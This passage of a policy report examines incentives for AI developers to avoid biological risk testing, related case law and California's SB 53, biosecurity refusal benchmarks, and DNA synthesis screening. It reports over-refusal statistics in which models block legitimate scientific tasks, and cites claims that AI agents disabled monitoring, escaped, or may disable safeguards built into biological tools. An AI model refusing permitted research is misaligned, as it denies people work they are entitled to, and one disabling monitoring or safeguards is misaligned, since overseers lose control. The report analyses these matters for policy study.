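The best-documented case at a company that develops advanced AI concerns Meta's research on teenagers who use its social media platforms, rather than biology. The case centers on attorney–client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of court. Privilege protects communication between a client and a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a company may be tempted to involve lawyers early in its research to make worries and drafts look like legal advice.

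In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to hand over four documents to the District of Columbia, which was suing the company. Her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which Meta's researchers passed on advice from its lawyers. In two of them, the advice was to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign mental health research because of the litigation risk. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't protect advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct.

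The judge found only probable cause, however, and expressly left open whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 an appeals court declined to overturn the order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision is only a limited endorsement of the order. In January, a federal judge in California had ruled the other way on certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field (2026), *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*.

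Whistleblowers allege that Meta's lawyers screened and sometimes vetoed safety research on its virtual reality products to "establish plausible deniability", according to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers*. A letter to Meta from a group of senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), says that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. It also says that legal staff wanted to avoid "actual knowledge" of children using the platform. Under the federal children's privacy law, a service aimed at a general audience takes on duties once it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

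Whistleblower Aid, which represents the whistleblowers, adds in its statement *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* that Meta hired outside vendors as "research enforcers". If this is true, Meta used at least three of the methods open to Marlow: narrow questions, lawyers and contractors. *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Meta's reply that the allegations were "stitched together".

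A smaller ruling came in a copyright lawsuit over Meta's alleged use of pirated books to train its AI models. An employee had switched a log to the status "LEGAL_REVIEW", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected the lawyers' entries but not those of a colleague who was just carrying out a compliance policy. Marlow therefore couldn't make a biological test privileged by relabeling it, though a lawyer's comments on the result might well stay secret.

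### The cost of finding out

A simple model shows why a company might prefer not to test. Let *p* be the chance that its AI model is dangerous, *t* the cost of testing and *S* the cost of safeguards. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm, and *L* the company's liability if it does. The expected costs are:

**testing: t + pS**

**not testing: p × h × L**

Suppose Marlow puts *p* at 0.2, *t* at $2 million, *S* at $100 million, *h* at 0.001 and *L* at $10 billion. The expected cost of testing is $2 million + 0.2 × $100 million, or $22 million. The expected cost of not testing is 0.2 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $2 million. Marlow therefore saves $20 million by not testing, and an expected penalty above that amount would make testing the cheaper option. If regulators would notice a missing test only half the time, the actual penalty would have to exceed $40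 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Free testing would hardly help, because it would save Marlow only $2 million. Most of the gap comes from the safeguards. If Marlow already had most of them and needed to spend only another $10 million, testing would cost $4 million, and an expected penalty above $2 million would be enough.

In this example, Marlow cares only about expected cost, the test is always right, and safeguards remove all the danger. The most important assumption is that Marlow must pay for safeguards once it finds a danger. Safeguards for a model known to be dangerous cost $100 million and avoid only $10 million of expected liability, so Marlow would ignore the result if it were free to. Testing is expensive because a framework, a law or its own staff would force the company to act on what it found. A rule that imposes duties only when a company finds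 a danger therefore rewards companies for not testing.

The least certain number is *h*, which nobody has estimated well. If it were 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the two choices would cost the same. Marlow counts only what it could be made to pay, but for society, testing and safeguards are worth the money even at 0.1 percent if an attack would do more than $110 billion in damage, as a severe epidemic easily could.

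The leading developers do run biological tests, so the model omits important incentives, such as reputation, staff who want to know the answer, and customers who ask for evidence. In Europe, developers also have a legal duty to evaluate their models. The model is probably better at predicting whether a company will run the optional second trial, which is expensive and might overturn a reassuring result, than whether it will test at all.

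### What the law counts as knowing

How well ignorance protects a company depends on which law it may have broken. American courts apply a doctrine called wilful blindness to people who deliberately avoid the truth. Its main modern statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by SEB. It hired an attorney to check whether its product infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he cleared it. The law firm Finnegan notes that the Court could see no motive for this silence except to keep plausible deniability.

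The Court required a patent holder to show knowledge, but accepted wilful blindness in its place. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. If Marlow's chief biologist tells an executive that the model has very probably crossed its threshold, and the executive cancels the trial to avoid learning the result, he seems to meet both conditions. If he has never asked and nobody has told him, he may not hold the belief at all. Rawnsley (2011) noticed this gap and wrote that the ruling might give "a margin of comfort" to defendants who had taken no steps to avoid learning the truth.

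The doctrine came from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the Court's version might apply to every federal crime that involves knowledge. That version doesn't automatically govern state laws such as SB 53.

The False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for federal money, is stricter with companies that avoid learning the truth. It defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, or reckless disregard of whether information is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, and it can recover three times its losses. If Marlow sold its model to a federal agency and certified biological tests that it had never checked, it might be liable for reckless disregard. But the law applies only where federal money is involved, and the false statement has to matter to the payment.

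Company directors have a duty to stay informed. In the Caremark case of 1996, a Delaware judge wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Shareholders rarely won such cases until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019, which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria, but the reports hadn't reached the board, which had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business.

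A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither ruling followed a trial, so neither court made a final finding that the directors had failed in their duty.

Delaware law also governs the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI. A court could plausibly treat biological misuse as a central risk for such developers, and directors who said nobody had told them about it would then be helping the shareholders' case. The duty is still fairly weak, because shareholders must show bad faith and any damages go to the company rather than the public. Even a poor reporting system usually satisfies a court, so Marlow might need only a committee that reads a one-page summary every quarter. Directors can also be liable for consciously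 ignoring a warning that reaches them, which gives managers a reason to soften warnings.

### The good-faith exception in SB 53

California's SB 53 bans companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the wording of the ban, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, doesn't include a knowledge requirement. The exception covers only statements that are reasonable as well as made in good faith, so an honest belief isn't enough.

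Suppose Marlow's chief executive announces that its model poses no serious biological risk. She believes this because the company has never run a proper test. She has spoken in good faith, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable if she had refused her scientists' request for such a test. In that respect, the exception protects ignorance less than *Global-Tech* does. She would be safer saying only that Marlow ran the tests in its framework and found no significant uplift, which would be true however narrow the tests were.

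She could also say nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay completely silent, since they must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. But this requirement covers only the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, so a test that Marlow never planned doesn't appear anywhere.

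The California State Assembly's analysis lists the exception as a late addition, alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too. Even the original $10 million would have been half of what Marlow saves by not testing. There is still a good argument for the exception. Biological risk is so uncertain that honest scientists will sometimes be wrong, and a company penalized for every mistaken estimate would publish as few estimates as it could.

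### When candor becomes evidence

If a company can be punished for what its own tests reveal, it has another reason not to run them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows how this can happen. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state also says OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

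California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own statements. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations. The Florida Attorney General's Office has gone further in a separate consumer protection case, seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. An executive who reads these complaints could reasonably conclude that it is safer to receive fewer written warnings.

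But silence wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI, because the California complaint also alleges a lack of transparency. CBS News reports an allegation that the company "ignored or missed" signs of its agents escaping. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about them, but even if it missed them, the state can still argue that it monitored its models badly.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that fear of liability suppresses findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that in cyber insurance, companies have buried the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which prevents others from learning from them. In its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the Meta order threatened privilege for routine advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits. Companies need to be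 able to ask a lawyer privately what a bad result means for them, but it is harder to see why privilege should cover advice to remove the result from the research.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency lowers liability for responsible developers. This is plausible where an industry has accepted standards, because a company can use its records to show that it met them. AI developers have no agreed standard for biological testing, so Marlow's records might only show that it knew about a danger and guessed wrong about how to respond.

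Marlow's figures show how much punishing candor can matter. If Marlow expects a finding of danger to bring another $50 million in legal costs, even if it adds the safeguards, testing costs $2 million plus a fifth of $150 million, or $32 million. The expected penalty for not testing would have to exceed $30 million, 50% more than before.

### A duty to test and protection for results

The most direct remedy is to make failure to test an offense in itself, so that staying ignorant is no longer the cheaper option. But a company could meet that duty with a weak test. Suppose Marlow finds one that costs $500,000 and detects only a tenth of dangerous models. Its expected safeguard costs fall to $2 million and its expected liability is $1.8 million, for a total of $4.3 million, compared with $22 million for a test that works. Marlow would save $17.7 million while complying with the duty. The duty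 therefore needs a minimum standard for the test, set by someone other than the company.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes requiring companies to document their risks and open the records to outside scrutiny. Courts and the public could then judge how carefully a developer had managed a danger, which would give developers a reason to manage it well. Required records would also ease the engineer's dilemma about the email. If every developer had to write down its doubts, a company would no longer look worse than its rivals for having doubts on file, and it would look worse if the file were missing.

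Protecting companies that disclose results would make honesty less risky for them. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which shield a company from some liability if it reports a risk early. They also favored tiered disclosure, with general lessons going to a wide audience and sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. That suits biology well, since a public account of exactly how a model helps with a weapon could help an attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends voluntary, anonymized reporting to a government database, with companies receiving useful analysis in return.

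A safe harbor can be too generous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies certified against a standard, which would recreate the problem Krawiec found in rules that rewarded the appearance of a compliance program. A narrower safe harbor would bar regulators from penalizing Marlow for finding and promptly reporting a danger, but leave it fully liable for what it did next. If Marlow reported serious uplift in March and was still selling the model without new safeguards in June, the report would be evidence against it.

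## How far biological safeguards differ between companies

Finding and reporting a danger protects people only once the company installs safeguards. Large developers usually combine several, so that one may catch a request that another misses. Developers call this strategy defence-in-depth, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

### The layers and what outsiders can see

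| Layer | How it works | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Most of it, by asking questions and recording the answers |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks requests and answers, and blocks dangerous ones | Whether a question gets through, and often whether the filter or the model stopped it |
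| Account checks | The company verifies who its customers are or where they are | The sign-up rules, but not how strictly staff apply them |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved scientists get a version with fewer restrictions | That the program exists, and any conditions the company publishes |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many conversations | Very little beyond what the company reports |
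| Weight security | Controls on staff and systems keep thieves from copying the model | Very little until a theft becomes public |

For its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, checked which safeguards its members name in their safety frameworks. All of them named refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some named custom-built filters or monitoring of users over time, and the Forum still classed identity checks as experimental. None of the frameworks specified which measures suit biological risk. Access for vetted researchers has spread since then. Anthropic has such an arrangement for Mythos 5, and OpenAI announced its Rosalind Biodefense program around June 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

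Companies also disclose very different amounts about the same layer of safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their biological filters were robust. Google DeepMind's report on its safeguards contained almost no information about them.

Combining safeguards multiplies protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose Marlow's trained refusals and its filter each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss one in a hundred. If both have the same weakness, they could still miss one in ten. The system card would list two safeguards in either case.

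### The BioTIER study

The broadest public comparison of refusals comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers with 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and each question needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. There are three sets:

- 249 questions on the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for practically everyone.
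- 149 questions on research with notable potential for misuse, which models should answer only for verified scientists.
- 144 questions on harmless biology, some of them close to dangerous subjects, which models should always answer.

The team asked each model every question ten times. A question blocked by the provider's filter counted as refused. Otherwise, three AI models judged whether the reply contained the substance of what the user asked for, and they agreed in about 96 percent of cases. Vague or evasive replies counted as refusals, but a useful answer still counted as an answer if it came with a warning.

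On the 398 questions in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for a DeepSeek model to 96.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models exceeded 90 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4 percent, and three Mistral models refused between 9 and 10 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 percent. There were only ten questions that every model consistently refused.

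Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent, and the others in that group answered between 86 and 90 percent. The questions these models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, rather than spread across biology in general.

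A single topic, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Companies with very different policies, including the strictest, had all missed the same topic, and you could not have found this gap from their overall scores.

Several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

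### Four models tested twice

SecureBio tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same questions and grading. The table gives the share of dangerous questions each model refused.

| Model | May | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | About 0 |

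Google's improvement came from a filter outside the model. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter, and in July almost all of them did. Gemini's answers to harmless questions barely changed, which is good evidence that a company can refuse far more of the dangerous requests it receives with little effect on ordinary users.

The declines at OpenAI and xAI are harder to interpret. Both models were already answering nearly all the harmless questions in May, so the test had little room to show any benefit from looser safeguards. The companies may have wanted to stop blocking legitimate dual-use research, but the changes were spread across the dangerous topics too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats the shifts as evidence that developers adjust safeguards after release. A system card that is accurate at release can therefore be badly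 out of date a few weeks later.

### What refusal rates leave out

A refusal rate measures only whether a model answers, so a weak model that gives a useless reply to a dangerous question scores as badly as a strong one that gives expert advice. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe their scores as measuring limits on access to information rather than uplift. They asked only single questions and didn't test deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The test also didn't cover account checks, monitoring or weight security.

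A model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in matched groups of three. The tasks in each group were nearly identical except for the target: a harmless human protein, one from a moderately dangerous organism, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused or deflected 94.9 percent of these tasks, the highest rate of the 19 models, but it refused fewer than 30 percent of the dangerous questions in BioTIER.

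A third of the protein tasks were harmless, and Kimi must have refused at least 84 percent of those, so its refusals depended little on whether a task was dangerous. The contrast with BioTIER could come from differences in the subject matter, the instructions given to the model, or the service each team used to access it.

Weidener and colleagues prefer a score that subtracts a model's refusal rate on harmless targets from its refusal rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this score but seventh in overall refusals. The score is better than overall refusals because a model can't do well on it by refusing everything. But it counts every refusal on the most dangerous targets as correct, even though some of those requests are legitimate, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which is how some antidotes work.

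### Open-weight models

Open-weight models score badly partly because their developers have fewer safeguards available. A company that runs its own model can put a filter in front of it and suspend accounts. People who download a model's weights can choose not to run a filter, and can retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Mistral released a safety filter called Shieldstral without disclosing how it performs on major biosecurity tasks, according to *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biotechnology company LatchBio.

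OpenAI makes both closed and open-weight models, which allows a rough comparison within one company. GPT-5, which is closed, refused 73.4 percent of the dangerous questions, and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1 percent. The models also differ in size and ability, so the 26-point gap isn't due only to how OpenAI released them.

SecureBio argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if permissive open models are almost as capable, and estimates that open models are around four months behind. The most permissive model in the study answered 95 percent of the dangerous questions by itself. This is a strong argument against judging public safety by the best company's score, but a weaker one against safeguards at that company. The newest closed models are the most likely to give help that is unavailable elsewhere, and even a few months' delay gives governments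 and laboratories time to prepare.

### Why the rest differ

Newer models generally refuse more of BioTIER's dangerous questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9 to 12 percent, compared with about 45 to 54 percent for the Gemini 3 series in the first round of tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused 11 to 26 percent, and its GPT-5 generation refused about 47 to 73 percent. Model size has a less consistent effect. GPT-5 mini refused 46.9 percent, while the smaller GPT-5 nano refused 59.6 percent.

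Some of the difference in refusal rates reflects how dangerous the company thinks each model is. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 percent of the dangerous questions, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused 28.1 percent. Anthropic had adopted stronger safeguards for Opus 4 and concentrated them in its most capable models. A weaker model may therefore score low because the company decided its answers were not worth blocking.

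Companies also seem to disagree about what counts as legitimate science. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A company might believe that everyone should get answers to the 149 questions SecureBio would reserve for verified scientists. If its model answered all of those and refused all 249 in the most dangerous set, it would score 63 percent. Such a view could explain a score in the sixties, but not Mistral's 9 or 10 percent.

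Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests openly aimed at harm, with no medical or defensive purpose, and tested models on them. Seven models refused every time, and another refused 96 percent of the time. Three models, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, each refused only one attempt in 75. It is hard to think of a view of legitimate science that would favor answering these requests, so cost or neglect more likely explains the low refusal rates.

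The data can't distinguish a company that couldn't afford better safeguards from one that gave them little thought. Both would get the same score, and only internal budgets and records would show the difference. National origin explains less than one might expect. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian developers in how often their models refused harmless tasks, but the test included only six Asian models and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

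### Scientists' complaints about over-refusal

Refusals disrupt research more when an AI agent carries out a long task, because a single refusal can stop all the work that depends on it. Weidener and colleagues, of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, complain that, on tasks their field considers routine, one provider flatly refuses prompts that another answers fluently. They cite an earlier test of protein-design tools in which three of six leading models refused every task.

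*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the complaint. The researchers gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4 percent.

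In BioTIER, by contrast, most models answered more than 98 percent of harmless questions, but those questions are mostly short and conceptual. The tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are longer and often mention pathogens or toxins, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that all of them are perfectly safe. A virologist analyzing data may be refused constantly, even though a student asking how vaccines work will rarely be refused.

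The comparison with hazardous tasks needs more caution. The researchers wrote those tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the legitimate tasks were full of them. The result is good evidence that filters react to vocabulary more than to the underlying biology, but it doesn't show that companies block more legitimate research than dangerous research in everyday use. The researchers work for American Wetware and LatchBio, biotechnology companies that have an interest in less restrictive models.

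Still, some refusals seem to add no safety. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling harmless targets from dangerous ones, and no better at catching the dangerous ones. Refusals can also affect which model is most useful. In *BioSecBench-Function*, a test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 led on one measure of correct answers, but Grok 4.6 led when refusals counted as failures.

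### GovAI's seven recommendations

Companies could settle some of these disputes by publishing comparable figures. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, which in substance ask developers to:

1. report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless requests;
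2. report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do when they succeed;
3. report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration;
4. specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift increases within a capability tier;
5. report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings;
6. create trusted-access programs for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
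7. add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

The third would probably change the most. A deployment configuration is a way of offering a model, with its own users, filters and instructions. Suppose Marlow sells one model through its own app, where it refuses 95 percent of dangerous questions, and through a cloud company, where it refuses 60 percent. If nine-tenths of its customers use the app, Marlow can truthfully report an average of 91.5 percent. An attacker would choose the cloud version, so the relevant figure is 60 percent.

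RefusalBench suggests that such gaps could be large. In that benchmark, 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals came with the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues attribute more to filtering by the company's service than to the model's own reasoning. The same model might behave quite differently on a platform without that filter. The team also tested five models under four sets of general instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A business that builds a product on one of those three could therefore change its safeguards substantially just by rewriting the instructions.

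The fifth recommendation would help explain the changes SecureBio found between May and July, because OpenAI and xAI would have to say what they had changed and why. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a preliminary framework for combining evidence on all the layers into overall "safeguard levels". Until someone develops it, a company could do well on every shared benchmark even if its monitoring team was too small to read the alerts.

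### Specialized biological AI tools

Scientists also use AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. Few of these tools have any safeguards. The figure usually cited is about 3 percent of 375 tools, which comes from a dataset that Villalobos and Atanasov described in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* for the research organization Epoch AI.

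The 3 percent figure is rough. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy describes access controls as widely used for biological tools, which is hard to reconcile with 3 percent unless the two figures cover different things. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has since enlarged the database to 1,196 models. Epoch's staff checked by hand every safeguard they recorded, but they relied on AI alone to annotate 1,124 of the models, so they may have missed some safeguards.

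The laws in California, New York and the EU mostly miss biological AI tools, because they apply to general-purpose models and use computing power to decide which ones to cover. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says it is an open question whether computing power predicts how capable or dangerous a biological tool is. The article *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that extra computing power has brought only modest or inconsistent gains, and that experts suspect data is the tighter constraint. If so, a small tool trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a much larger one.

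Peppin (2025) notes that an American executive order, since rescinded, tried to allow for this by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold would cover more tools, but compute would still be the wrong measure if data matters more. GovAI adds that many research groups in different countries make these tools, whereas only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots. A university team that releases a tool alongside a journal article is unlikely to have a safety framework or anyone to enforce it.

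Safeguards inside the tools are not very reliable either. Some developers remove data on dangerous pathogens before training, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model. General-purpose AI agents are also increasingly able to choose and operate biological tools for people who lack the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that protections built into a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

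The safeguards on general-purpose models are therefore becoming part of the protection for specialized tools too. Scientists complain most about refusals in protein design and similar work, so a company that loosens its filters to satisfy them may also open the easiest route to tools with no safeguards of their own. The Forum recommends extra authorization, logging and human review for the riskier uses, backed by controls outside AI such as DNA synthesis screening.

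## Screening DNA orders, from voluntary pledges to verified suppliers

If a model's safeguards fail, a DNA supplier can still refuse to make the material for a weapon, provided it recognizes what the customer is ordering. The leading suppliers have screened orders under a voluntary agreement since 2009. Under a policy the White House adopted in November 2026, a federal agency will test how well they do this, but the policy covers only buyers who receive federal research money.

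### How a supplier screens an order

An order for synthetic DNA is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. A university virologist working on a vaccine might order a gene from a dangerous virus.

The supplier's software compares the customer's sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looking for "sequences of concern". Under the definition in use until October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence counted if its best match was to an organism or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Because of this exception, suppliers did not have to investigate ordinary genes that dangerous microbes share with harmless ones.

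The virologist's gene matches, so the supplier's staff check that she works for a legitimate institution, has a legitimate need for the material and raises no red flags. They also check the institution's legal standing and whether it has a reason to use synthetic DNA. They then fill, delay or reject the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. If they can't resolve their doubts, they may report the order to the authorities. If they ship the gene, they keep a record of the transfer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that every party to such a transfer keep one.

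Screening software can miss a dangerous sequence, and staff can accept a bad explanation for one it flagged. A supplier with excellent software but an overworked reviewer may therefore ship DNA it should have refused.

### Why AI companies want screening in law

On June 3, 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA orders in a letter carried by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They wrote that AI may "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. If so, it matters more that the material is hard to get. They asked Congress to act that session,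 set uniform rules for all manufacturers and require records that would let investigators trace an order.

Screening has a big advantage over the safeguards on any one model, because it works whichever model the attacker used. A supplier can stop an order even if the attacker prepared it with an open-weight model whose refusals somebody had removed.

AI companies also have a self-interested reason to support mandatory screening. As ChinaTalk points out, the burden falls mostly on DNA suppliers and has little effect on AI development, so Altman and Amodei were asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own. They may still be right, and many suppliers agree with them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), an executive at a DNA supplier asks for national standards, oversight and real consequences for companies that ignore them.

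Gammack also explains why a legal duty to screen wouldn't be enough. Most systems check whether sequences resemble known threats, but AI is helping scientists design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. AI therefore makes screening more necessary, but also less reliable unless the software improves.

### From a shared protocol to self-attestation

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed in the United States as a series of reactive steps by government and private companies. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to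 Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, members check sequences and customers, keep records and follow guidelines for alerting the authorities.

Gammack calls voluntary screening of DNA orders "largely an honor system". Member companies agreed on how a responsible company should behave and asked one another to comply, much as chemical companies did in Responsible Care. When researchers covertly tested suppliers, most shipped material they should have questioned.

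In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a framework that made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework also covered contract research organizations, "cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers, and makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's laboratory.

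Suppliers had to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, but they could choose the software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists commercial services, open-source tools and in-house systems as acceptable. Suppliers were supposed to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, where they existed.

A supplier showed that it followed the framework by attestation, its own signed statement without outside proof. In its three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies acknowledges the rule for federally funded buyers, "self-attests" to complying with the framework, and agrees to update the statement if anything changes. The statement doesn't name the company's software, give a test result or identify who reviews flagged orders.

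Molecular Assemblies may have screened every order carefully, but a supplier that screened nothing could have published the same three sentences. Attestation clearly fails the second of the three tests for telling theatre from real compliance, because any supplier willing to sign would have met the requirement. It still had some value, since a signed statement puts a company on record, which makes a lie easier to prove later, and gives buyers a simple way to avoid suppliers that won't sign.

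### How skipping the check can win the order

Harrow and Pike are imaginary DNA suppliers. Each charges about $1,000 for a typical order, but only Harrow screens its orders. One order in 50 needs a specialist's review, which costs Harrow $300 in staff time and delays the shipment by several days. Software costs Harrow another $4 per order, so screening averages $10 per order, or about 1 percent of the price.

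Pike's advantage is trivial for most customers but much larger for the virologist, whose orders trigger a review nearly every time. Pike will send her gene several days sooner and without questions. It therefore tends to attract the orders that most need checking, from honest scientists as well as from anyone with something to hide.

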